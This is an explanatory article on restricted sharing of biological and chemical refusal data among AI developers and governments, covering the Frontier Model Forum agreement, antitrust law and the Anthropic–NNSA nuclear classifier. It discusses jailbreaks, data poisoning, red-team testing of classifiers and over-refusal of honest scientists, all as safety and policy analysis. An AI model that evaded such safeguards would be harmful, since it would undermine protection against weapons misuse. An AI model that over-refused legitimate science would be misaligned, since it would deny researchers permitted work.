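# Restricted sharing of biological and chemical refusal data among AI developers and governments

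## What refusal data for biological and chemical hazards contains, and why it is kept private

Refusal data consists of prompts, with labels or model answers attached, that AI developers use to train language models to decline hazardous requests and answer harmless ones, or to test whether they do. For biological and chemical weapons, the most realistic prompts come from working specialists, and the people who hold these prompts seldom publish them. Companies share some of this data with each other through an industry forum, and some goes to government testing institutes. Non-profits hold some as well and release it only to applicants they have vetted, an arrangement called gated access.

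Much of biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate science and for causing harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about the same virus in nearly the same words, so a model can answer a request it should decline (under-refusal) or decline one it should answer (over-refusal). Company policies often group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

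### How developers use the data

The most direct use of refusal data is to train the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes two main methods in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, including both refusals and helpful, harmless answers, and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and the developer turns their preferences into a reward signal.

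Both methods change the model's behaviour without removing the underlying information, and further training can reverse the change. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. It matters less in a closed model, because users can reach it only through the developer's service, where the developer can add a second layer of protection.

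That second layer is usually a safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks hazardous content in a conversation. The developer trains it on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a passage is harmful. Blocking starts at a chosen probability, and a cautious setting blocks many honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Developers can also block different content for different customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong biology safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos for organisations that pass a verification programme.

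Refusal data is also used to test both layers, and testing them separately can reveal problems that a test of the finished product alone would miss. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio (2026), describes tests of OpenAI's newest model before its November launch. The model refused every request in a benchmark about evading the screening of DNA orders when the classifiers were on, but an early variant rarely refused when they were off, so the classifiers had been responsible for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the classifiers.

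### Why a set needs both sides of the boundary

In a harmless, invented example, a museum's staff train its chatbot to refuse questions that would help burglars, such as "Which nights is the alarm off?" The chatbot may learn only to refuse questions containing the word "alarm". It would then turn away a visitor who asks what to do if the alarm sounds, but answer a burglar who asks on which evening nobody would notice an open side door. The staff need permitted prompts that sound like burglary to fix the first error, and hazardous prompts that don't to fix the second. Adding many unrelated questions, such as ones about the café's opening hours, would fix neither.

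Biological sets work the same way, except that only a specialist can write the difficult prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test set from SecureBio, uses "close-to-boundary" for permitted questions on risky subjects, such as questions about high-level or commonly known facts. When two of the strictest models tested wrongly refused permitted prompts, the prompts were mostly on these topics and rarely on general biology. A test set without close-to-boundary prompts would have understated how often both models wrongly refuse.

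### What there is to share

"Sharing refusal data" can mean handing over any of several quite different things.

| What the holder shares | What a recipient can do with it | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A taxonomy of hazardous topics | Look for gaps in its own data; agree with other developers on what to refuse | Which areas worry the experts, in general terms |
| Prompts without answers | Test any model; add its own refusals and train on them | What a specialist would think to ask |
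| Prompts with graded answers | Train a classifier; measure how much harm a partial answer does | Hazardous content, with marks showing which of it is right |
| A trained classifier | Filter conversations without ever seeing the training examples | Where the filter draws its line, which an attacker could study unobserved |
| Test results | Compare models; find badly protected topics | Which models and topics are least protected |

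Answers that experts have graded for accuracy are more sensitive than "refuse" or "permit" labels, which reveal little, because a collection of graded answers is close to a corrected manual. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model supplied the substance of what the prompt asked for, and they acknowledge that a wrong answer to a dangerous question differs from an accurate, usable one. They plan to score answer quality next, which would measure danger much better but would also make the data much more dangerous if it leaked.

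A shared classifier gives the recipient protection without requiring it to handle the prompts. However, the recipient also adopts the maker's decisions about what to block, including the mistakes, and without the labelled examples it will have trouble working out why the classifier blocked a particular chemist's request. Test results are more sensitive when they are more detailed, so a single overall score can be published, but a breakdown by topic needs more caution.

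### The case for restriction

The main argument for keeping refusal data private is that it is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. This is obvious for graded answers. The argument also applies, though less strongly, to prompts without answers, because a good question shows which step matters and which difficulty a beginner would not have foreseen. The argument is weak for a taxonomy, at least while its headings stay general. Marshall and colleagues publish the outline of their taxonomy but share the full prompt set only with organisations that have a track record in AI safety research.

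Holders also keep test prompts private so that models aren't trained on them. Once the prompts circulate, they end up in training data, by accident or because a developer wants a good score, and the resulting model may refuse those prompts and little else. SecureBio withheld a set of prompts to detect this. If a model does much better on the released prompts than on the withheld ones, somebody has probably trained it on the released ones. A holder who shares prompts as training material can therefore no longer use them as a test.

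Refusal data also shows what safeguards miss. Marshall and colleagues found one theme on which most of the 52 models in their study answered every prompt. They published the finding but identified the theme only by a code. That decision is hard to fault, but it also keeps developers who are not already in contact with SecureBio from learning where the gap is.

Restriction also makes it harder for outside experts to challenge the labels, a cost its defenders mention less often. SecureBio's experts had to agree unanimously before a prompt was included, but its paper still acknowledges that the risk thresholds are partly subjective. A virologist who thinks a prompt is on the wrong side of the line can point to it if the set is public, but otherwise learns of the problem only when a model refuses a request.

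### The case for pooling

Refusal data is expensive to produce because it takes expert time. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts in BioTIER by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A developer who starts from nothing has to pay for that work again, and its data will probably have different gaps, since a company that employs several virologists may have no toxicologist. Developers who pool their data can share the cost and fill some of each other's gaps.

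The stronger argument for sharing is that a user refused by one model can try another. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping", and it takes no skill beyond knowing which models exist. A strict developer's refusals therefore protect the public only to the extent that other models of similar ability also refuse. The Frontier Model Forum similarly concedes that its members' safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models and add no safeguards. On this view, a developer that withholds good refusal data from a weaker competitor undermines its own protection.

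Pooling refusal data only partly fixes this. It helps developers who want their models to refuse but lack the data, and does nothing about developers who don't care. Nor does it make refusals last in an open-weight model that somebody else can retrain. It could also introduce a new weakness, because developers who all train on one set will all miss whatever that set leaves out. Marshall and colleagues, who favour a common minimum standard, raise this objection and propose addressing it with varied adversarial testing and regular revision of the taxonomy. Each additional recipient also adds another place from which the data can leak.

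In practice, most holders compromise by pooling their refusal data only among vetted parties. This leaves out anyone who cannot pass the vetting or does not know whom to ask. Academic groups and small open-weight developers are the most likely to be excluded, and they make do with public substitute datasets.

### How large the risk is

The argument for secrecy depends on how dangerous a model's help would be, and the evidence on that is mixed. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other sources such as web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of building a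 virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no uplift on its main measure.

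That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, put the gain on a typical task at roughly 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a substantial one.

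The design also has limits. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models are now well over a year old. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters cannot explain the low success rate, and the trial does not measure how effective filters are.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may get less from a model than experts do because they cannot recognise an incomplete answer and do not know what to ask next. If that is right, a leaked set of specialist prompts would give novices some of what they lack, and graded answers would give them more. This is the best empirical support for treating the prompts themselves as hazardous, but it is an inference that the trial did not test.

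AI appears to help novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on digital biosecurity tasks than novices with the internet alone. It also cites a critique arguing that laboratory trials of AI uplift understate the danger because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume.

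Developers rate their own models, each on its own scale. Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back new kinds of weapon. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had written that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not reach CB-2 either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

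OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) writes that Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse in the autumn of 2026 and banned the accounts. One account belonged to a researcher studying how H5N1 influenza adapts to mammals. Panjabi thinks AI has not yet removed the physical barriers to an attack, since an attacker still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

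All of this evidence concerns models, and none of it measures how much a leaked file of prompts would help someone who already has a permissive model. The case for secrecy depends on that quantity. Without it, it is sensible to judge each sharing arrangement on its details, most of which concern who holds the data, who may receive it and for what purposes, and what outsiders can check. The holder matters because a company, a government and a non-profit have different reasons to share the data. Panjabi points out that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in October 2026 leaves them largely responsible for deciding what their biosecurity safeguards should look like.

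## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about dangerous uses of their models under a voluntary agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The agreement covers biological and chemical risks and lets recipients use the information to train models to refuse, so it is an obvious route for sharing refusal data between competitors. It is hard to tell how much they have shared, because the Forum has published neither the text of the agreement nor any count of exchanges.

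### From mandate to agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023 and gave it the task of building secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

The agreement came twenty months after the Frontier Model Forum's launch. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025), members' experts and lawyers spent about a year of that time deciding what the firms could share and setting up legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum ran a simpler trial. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks (methods of getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms. The trial showed that the Forum could reach the right people,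 but because the material was already public, it gave little evidence of whether firms would share secrets.

Every member signed the agreement, and the Forum limited sharing to members. It has since described the arrangement in a February 2026 progress update and a longer May 2026 brief.

### What members may share

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Jailbreaks are one example, and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) is another.
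- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement's published categories do not mention refusal data by name. A batch of hazardous prompts that a model wrongly answers would presumably count as a vulnerability, and a test of a model's ability to answer questions about pathogens fits under capabilities of concern. Over-refusal is harder to place because a harmless question that a model declines is neither an attack nor a dangerous ability, though a broad reading could treat the mistake as a failure of "intended functionality". This matters because a useful dataset needs permitted prompts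 as well as hazardous ones, and the categories cover only the hazardous ones clearly.

Members can share files as well as descriptions. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions "information and artifacts" relating to jailbreaks.

### What recipients may do with it

Recipients may use shared information only for certain purposes, which the Forum calls covered uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the May brief, lists nine. The right-hand column below illustrates how each might apply to refusal data; the Forum gives no such examples.

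| Covered use | What it permits | A possible use of refusal data |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving threat detection and profiling attackers | Recognising a known group's way of asking |
| Safe development of models | Informing safety-specific development, including by making synthetic data for fine-tuning | Training a model to refuse what it now answers |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance | Planning for the day a filter fails |
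| Model evaluations | Informing benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Running another firm's prompts on one's own model |
| Safeguards | Improving defences against known attack methods | Retraining a safety classifier after a jailbreak |
| Safety research | Advancing research and enabling independent evaluations | Studying why models miss certain hazards |
| Safety guidance development | Informing internal policies and compliance procedures | Rewriting the rules on what to refuse |
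| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Flagging accounts that send similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in one's own systems | Checking for a gap that another firm found |

The permitted uses overlap so much that a safety team could usually find one that fits. Their main effect is to rule out commercial use, such as making a model better at biology or working out what a rival is about to release. This restriction is clear in principle but difficult to enforce, because a test of dangerous virology knowledge also largely tests useful virology knowledge. The Forum has not said who would detect a breach or what would happen to a member that committed one.

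### Synthetic data for fine-tuning

Of the uses the agreement covers, safe development of models is the most important for refusal data, because it is the only one that expressly mentions making training data. The agreement permits making synthetic data for fine-tuning that addresses "known safety gaps". Synthetic data consists of examples that a model writes, often by varying a few that people wrote.

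For example, suppose the museum from the previous section finds that its chatbot tells callers which door the cleaners leave unlocked. It sends a second museum the twelve questions that drew out the answer. Staff at the second museum try them on their own chatbot, which answers nine. They have a language model write several hundred variations in different words and languages, along with innocent questions about doors and cleaners. They pair each variation with a refusal and each innocent question with a helpful answer, ask a security specialist to check a sample, and train the chatbot on the result. Finally, they test it again on the original twelve questions, which they kept out of the training set.

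The method is useful for biological data because it turns a few specialist prompts into many. The recipient can also train only on the variations and keep the originals as a test. But if the variations are close paraphrases of the originals, a good score may reflect little more than memorization.

The method's main limitation is that it does not address gaps nobody has found. The variations also miss what the original prompts missed. A model that reliably refuses hazardous requests is bad at writing hazardous prompts, so a firm may need a version without safeguards to write them, and it then has to guard that version too. The generating model will also put some prompts on the wrong side of the boundary, and in biology it may take a specialist to notice.

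The Forum has not disclosed whether any member has used this permission. It also has not explained whether the limits on shared information apply to synthetic data that a recipient makes from it, which a firm would need to know before publishing its refusal training set.

### What members say they exchanged and built

The February 2026 update contains a short account of the exchange, which is the most specific one available publicly. Members shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories" (collections of known jailbreaks). The Frontier Model Forum says this helped the firms make their models safer and more secure.

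The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including documents on emerging practice for model outputs and accompanying evaluation datasets. This is the closest the Forum's public statements come to refusal data. The documents would presumably set out how a model should respond to an ambiguous question, for instance by refusing or by keeping to general facts, and the datasets would test whether it does. Members would then have something like a shared standard and a way to measure whose models meet it. The Forum does not mention chemistry when describing these resources, although the agreement covers chemical weapons.

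The Forum said it aimed to share more about the resources "later this year". In May it reported that the exchange had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" and practical resources against misuse, but gave no examples. By 10 September its *Publications* page listed three newer briefs on AI agent security, multilingual testing for CBRN and cyber risks, and agents that use biological tools. None of the titles matches the resources, and the Forum appears not to have released them by early December.

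An innocent explanation may be that the datasets are among the tools the Forum wants to distribute but that are too sensitive to publish. But the Forum promised only to share more about the resources, and describing how many prompts there are, who wrote them and how members' models scored overall would help an attacker very little. General guidance on how to answer dual-use questions is also much less sensitive than the prompts.

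### Which biological test results go to whom

Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum published guidance on how widely to report the results of biological safety tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a test into three tiers. Information stays in a narrow tier by default, and testers share it more widely only when they are confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

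| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Detailed descriptions of how an attack might unfold, in-depth methods, detailed results, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
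| Private | Developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need the information for a decision | Exploitable flaws in a particular model, training data and private datasets |

Specialist test prompts are private datasets, so they belong in the most restricted tier, which the Forum describes as information that testers should not share even with trusted networks. In a footnote, however, the Forum allows evaluators to consider sharing proprietary test sets through trusted networks, such as the Forum itself. Without this exception, the tier would rule out much of the pooling that the agreement allows.

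The guidance is less clear about data that teaches a model to refuse. Its passage on training data covers material that improves a model's performance on a biology benchmark. The Forum does not discuss hazardous refusal prompts, though its reasons for secrecy (misuse, commercial sensitivity and drawing attention to a danger) would apply to them too.

Some information moves between tiers depending on what the test finds. A tester who discovers an exploitable flaw should tell only those who need to know, and can share the finding more widely once the developer has fixed the flaw or after a set period, such as twelve months. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the details private. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders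 can check the claim.

Each of these rules is sensible, but together they give the public more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones, so published evaluations may make biological risk look lower than it is. The tiers are only recommendations, and the experts did not agree on all of them. Many wanted testers to publish how they enhanced a model's abilities, which affects how seriously to take a low score, but the Forum found too little consensus to put this in the public tier.

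### How the law shapes the design

Competitors who exchange information can face antitrust liability. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty alone can stop companies from cooperating, even where a court would eventually approve the arrangement.

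Antitrust uncertainty grew while the Forum was preparing its agreement. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that an answer often takes months, which is too long for an engineer who needs to warn a rival about a jailbreak. A standing agreement with fixed categories and uses partly avoids this problem, because lawyers can approve the type of exchange once instead of reviewing every message from scratch.

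Refusal data should be one of the easier cases under antitrust law. Giving a competitor a set of prompts does not fix a price or hold back a product, and existing law presumably permits some sharing of information about AI security risks, according to Just Security. An agreement by all six companies to refuse the same questions would be more legally sensitive, because competitors would be deciding together what their products do. The Forum's practice documents on model outputs are closer to such an agreement, which may be one reason the Forum calls them "emerging practice" and leaves the decision to each firm.

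Members have nevertheless been cautious. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect the copying of their models. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public. That last point is crucial for hazardous prompts, because a developer is unlikely to give a file to an agency that might have to release it.

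In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to settle the antitrust question. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help each other to address six kinds of AI risk, including the risk that a model helps someone make a CBRN or cyber weapon. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk, and would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. These conditions resemble the Forum's covered uses, but a court could examine whether a company had met them. The bill would also protect small developers outside the Forum. The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article, has a stake in the bill because it drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors.

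The antitrust debate became much more heated in the autumn, mostly over AI companies' request for an exemption that would let them slow down development together. Law360 reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*) and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies needed an exemption. Unlike sharing test prompts, a joint slowdown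 restricts output, which raises serious concerns under antitrust law. It would be unfortunate if the dispute over a slowdown delayed clear guidance on sharing prompts.

Intellectual property is a simpler concern. A company that shares specialist prompts, or the classifiers trained on them, may lose a competitive advantage. The agreement's covered uses reduce that loss by letting the company share its data for safety work without licensing it for anything else.

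Companies also worry that telling a competitor about a problem could oblige them to tell a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. In slides with the same title as the May brief, for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum stated that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

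The reasoning is persuasive for near misses. A firm that notices its filter letting through a certain kind of chemistry question should be able to warn others the same day, before its lawyers have decided whether this was an incident. The drawback is that a regulator may not hear about a weakness that all six leading developers know they have. The Forum responds that a good system would have a separate route for each kind of information, and that voluntary briefings can give governments some of what they would otherwise miss.

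### What outsiders can check

All public information about the agreement's benefits comes from the Forum, which depends on its member companies for support. Outsiders cannot currently establish how many items members have shared, which firms contributed them, or whether any member has ever shared a biological dataset. Outside measurements, such as SecureBio's, can show whether members' models refuse at different rates, but not whether the agreement has made those rates more similar.

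The Forum could publish more about these exchanges without revealing anything hazardous, such as the number in each category or the share that led a recipient to change a model. It could also report members' average refusal rate on a private test before and after they received a new set of prompts. This would be the most useful figure because it would measure the effect of sharing the prompts.

Because the agreement is voluntary, a member can benefit from what others share without contributing anything. A company still has some reason to help its rivals refuse dangerous requests, since a user refused by one model can try another. It has less reason to share its best refusal data if buyers choose its model partly because it wrongly refuses fewer legitimate biology questions. Companies would then be more willing to share jailbreaks, which embarrass all of them, than well-balanced refusal sets,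 which give their owner a competitive advantage. The little that the Forum has disclosed fits this guess but does not confirm it.

Members also use the Forum to protect their business. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three firms were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which is training a new model on the outputs of someone else's model in violation of the owner's terms of service. But Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to *counter* distillation.

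Forum members have both commercial and safety reasons to counter distillation. Meserole explains that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a copy could have much of the original's knowledge of biology and few of its refusals. If the copy were open-weight, no filter would make up for the lost safeguards. Still, companies outside the Forum will be suspicious of a channel whose members defend their products together, and the Forum could answer them better if it published more.

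### Why the scope is narrow, and who remains outside

The Frontier Model Forum says it deliberately limits its scope to a few well-defined risks. It contends that this lets it bring together the people building the defences at each company and give them information they can act on. In its view, a broader exchange would send them so much material of little use that they would stop taking part. This is a plausible reason to limit the topics but a much weaker reason to limit the membership, since a small developer with one biosecurity specialist would have at least as much use for a focused warning as Google does.

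The Forum justifies its membership by arguing that its six firms are at the frontier and are the ones most directly building solutions. That claim has become harder to defend. According to Just Security, SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company.

In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still "working to expand" sharing to such companies and exploring what it might share with governments. It has not publicly named a participant or a start date, and there was no sign by early December that the pilot had begun. Many members have their own voluntary channels to the US government, so they do not need the Forum to reach it.

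Academics are not the next group to be included under this plan. They benefit from the Forum mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, paid for a virology test that academic researchers can request. The Forum could also begin distributing finished safeguards. Anthropic has promised to share with it the work behind a classifier for nuclear questions.

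### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members want a second body with more power. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination that month.

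The new body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had wanted federal supervision, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The reports do not explain how the new body would enforce its standards.

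*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the plans, summarising The Information's reporting. The authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how they should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models.

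The authority's reported functions do not include pooling refusal data, but it might end up handling some anyway. Whoever tests a model's biological safeguards needs realistic prompts that the developer has not trained on. Without them, an auditor can do little more than read the developer's own results. If the authority held a set of such prompts, it would have to keep them from its founding companies. The Forum, by contrast, exists to give its members information they can use to improve their models. It would therefore make sense to keep the authority's test set separate from the Forum's data, even if the same companies pay for both.

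Membership is again contentious. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that these developers would then face rules they had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

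The authority did not appear to have launched by early December, and the government had begun to intervene. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would go further and create a regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test models before they were deployed, even internally.

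## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, turned some of its secret knowledge of nuclear weapons into material that Anthropic could use to build a safety classifier. The case is an unusually well-documented example of a government helping a developer recognise dangerous questions without explaining why they are dangerous. Governments that hold classified research on biological and chemical weapons face the same problem.

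### From a top-secret test to a filter

NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether it would give away dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

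The secure setting was necessary because only someone who knows a weapons secret can tell whether an answer reveals it, so Anthropic's own staff could not have marked the answers. The company did not disclose the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it. Anthropic has not disclosed the level or the number of indicators.

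An indicator can stand in for a secret. Suppose the maker of the museum's alarm knows that it fails when its battery is low and the room is cold. To keep the flaw secret, the maker tells the museum only to watch for callers who ask about both the battery and the heating. Staff can then spot a suspicious caller without knowing how to defeat the alarm.

However, they will struggle with cases the instruction doesn't mention, such as a caller who asks about the power supply and the weather, and will have to go back to the maker. The instruction also reveals a little about the flaw, since a clever member of staff could guess that it involves batteries and cold. A list of nuclear indicators probably has both weaknesses, so it would still need protection after NNSA had removed the secrets.

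Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Anthropic says it used the synthetic prompts to validate the classifier, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company also used them for training.

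| Step | What crossed between the two sides | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Claude | Anthropic's models went into a top-secret environment | The findings, which neither side published |
| Writing indicators | NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs | The classified knowledge behind the list |
| Making prompts | NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic wrote variations | Real conversations, which Anthropic kept private |
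| Checking labels | Anthropic sent results, and NNSA sent corrections | Any classified reasons for a correction |
| Live use | Neither side has described any further exchange | Users' conversations and the number of flags |

NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show a government agency what its users had typed. The synthetic prompts contained neither, so both could look at them and discuss whether the classifier had scored them correctly. By contrast, Anthropic hands over much of the sensitive material in its work with the American and British AI institutes, including its content policies and classifier scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

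By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. The company called it an experimental addition to its system for identifying misuse and said it monitored conversations. Anthropic did not claim that the classifier blocked answers or that Claude itself had learned to refuse more nuclear questions.

### How the test figures fit together

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The company said it had generated "hundreds" of prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300.

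Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the published percentages imply that about 73% were. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole set, so the harmful share was 3.8 / 5.2, or about 0.73. A set of 316 prompts, with 231 harmful (12 of them missed) and 85 harmless, would match all the published figures.

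Axios first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had marked as harmful, and later corrected its story. The difference matters because a false positive may put an engineering student under suspicion, while a missed conversation may involve someone trying to build a weapon.

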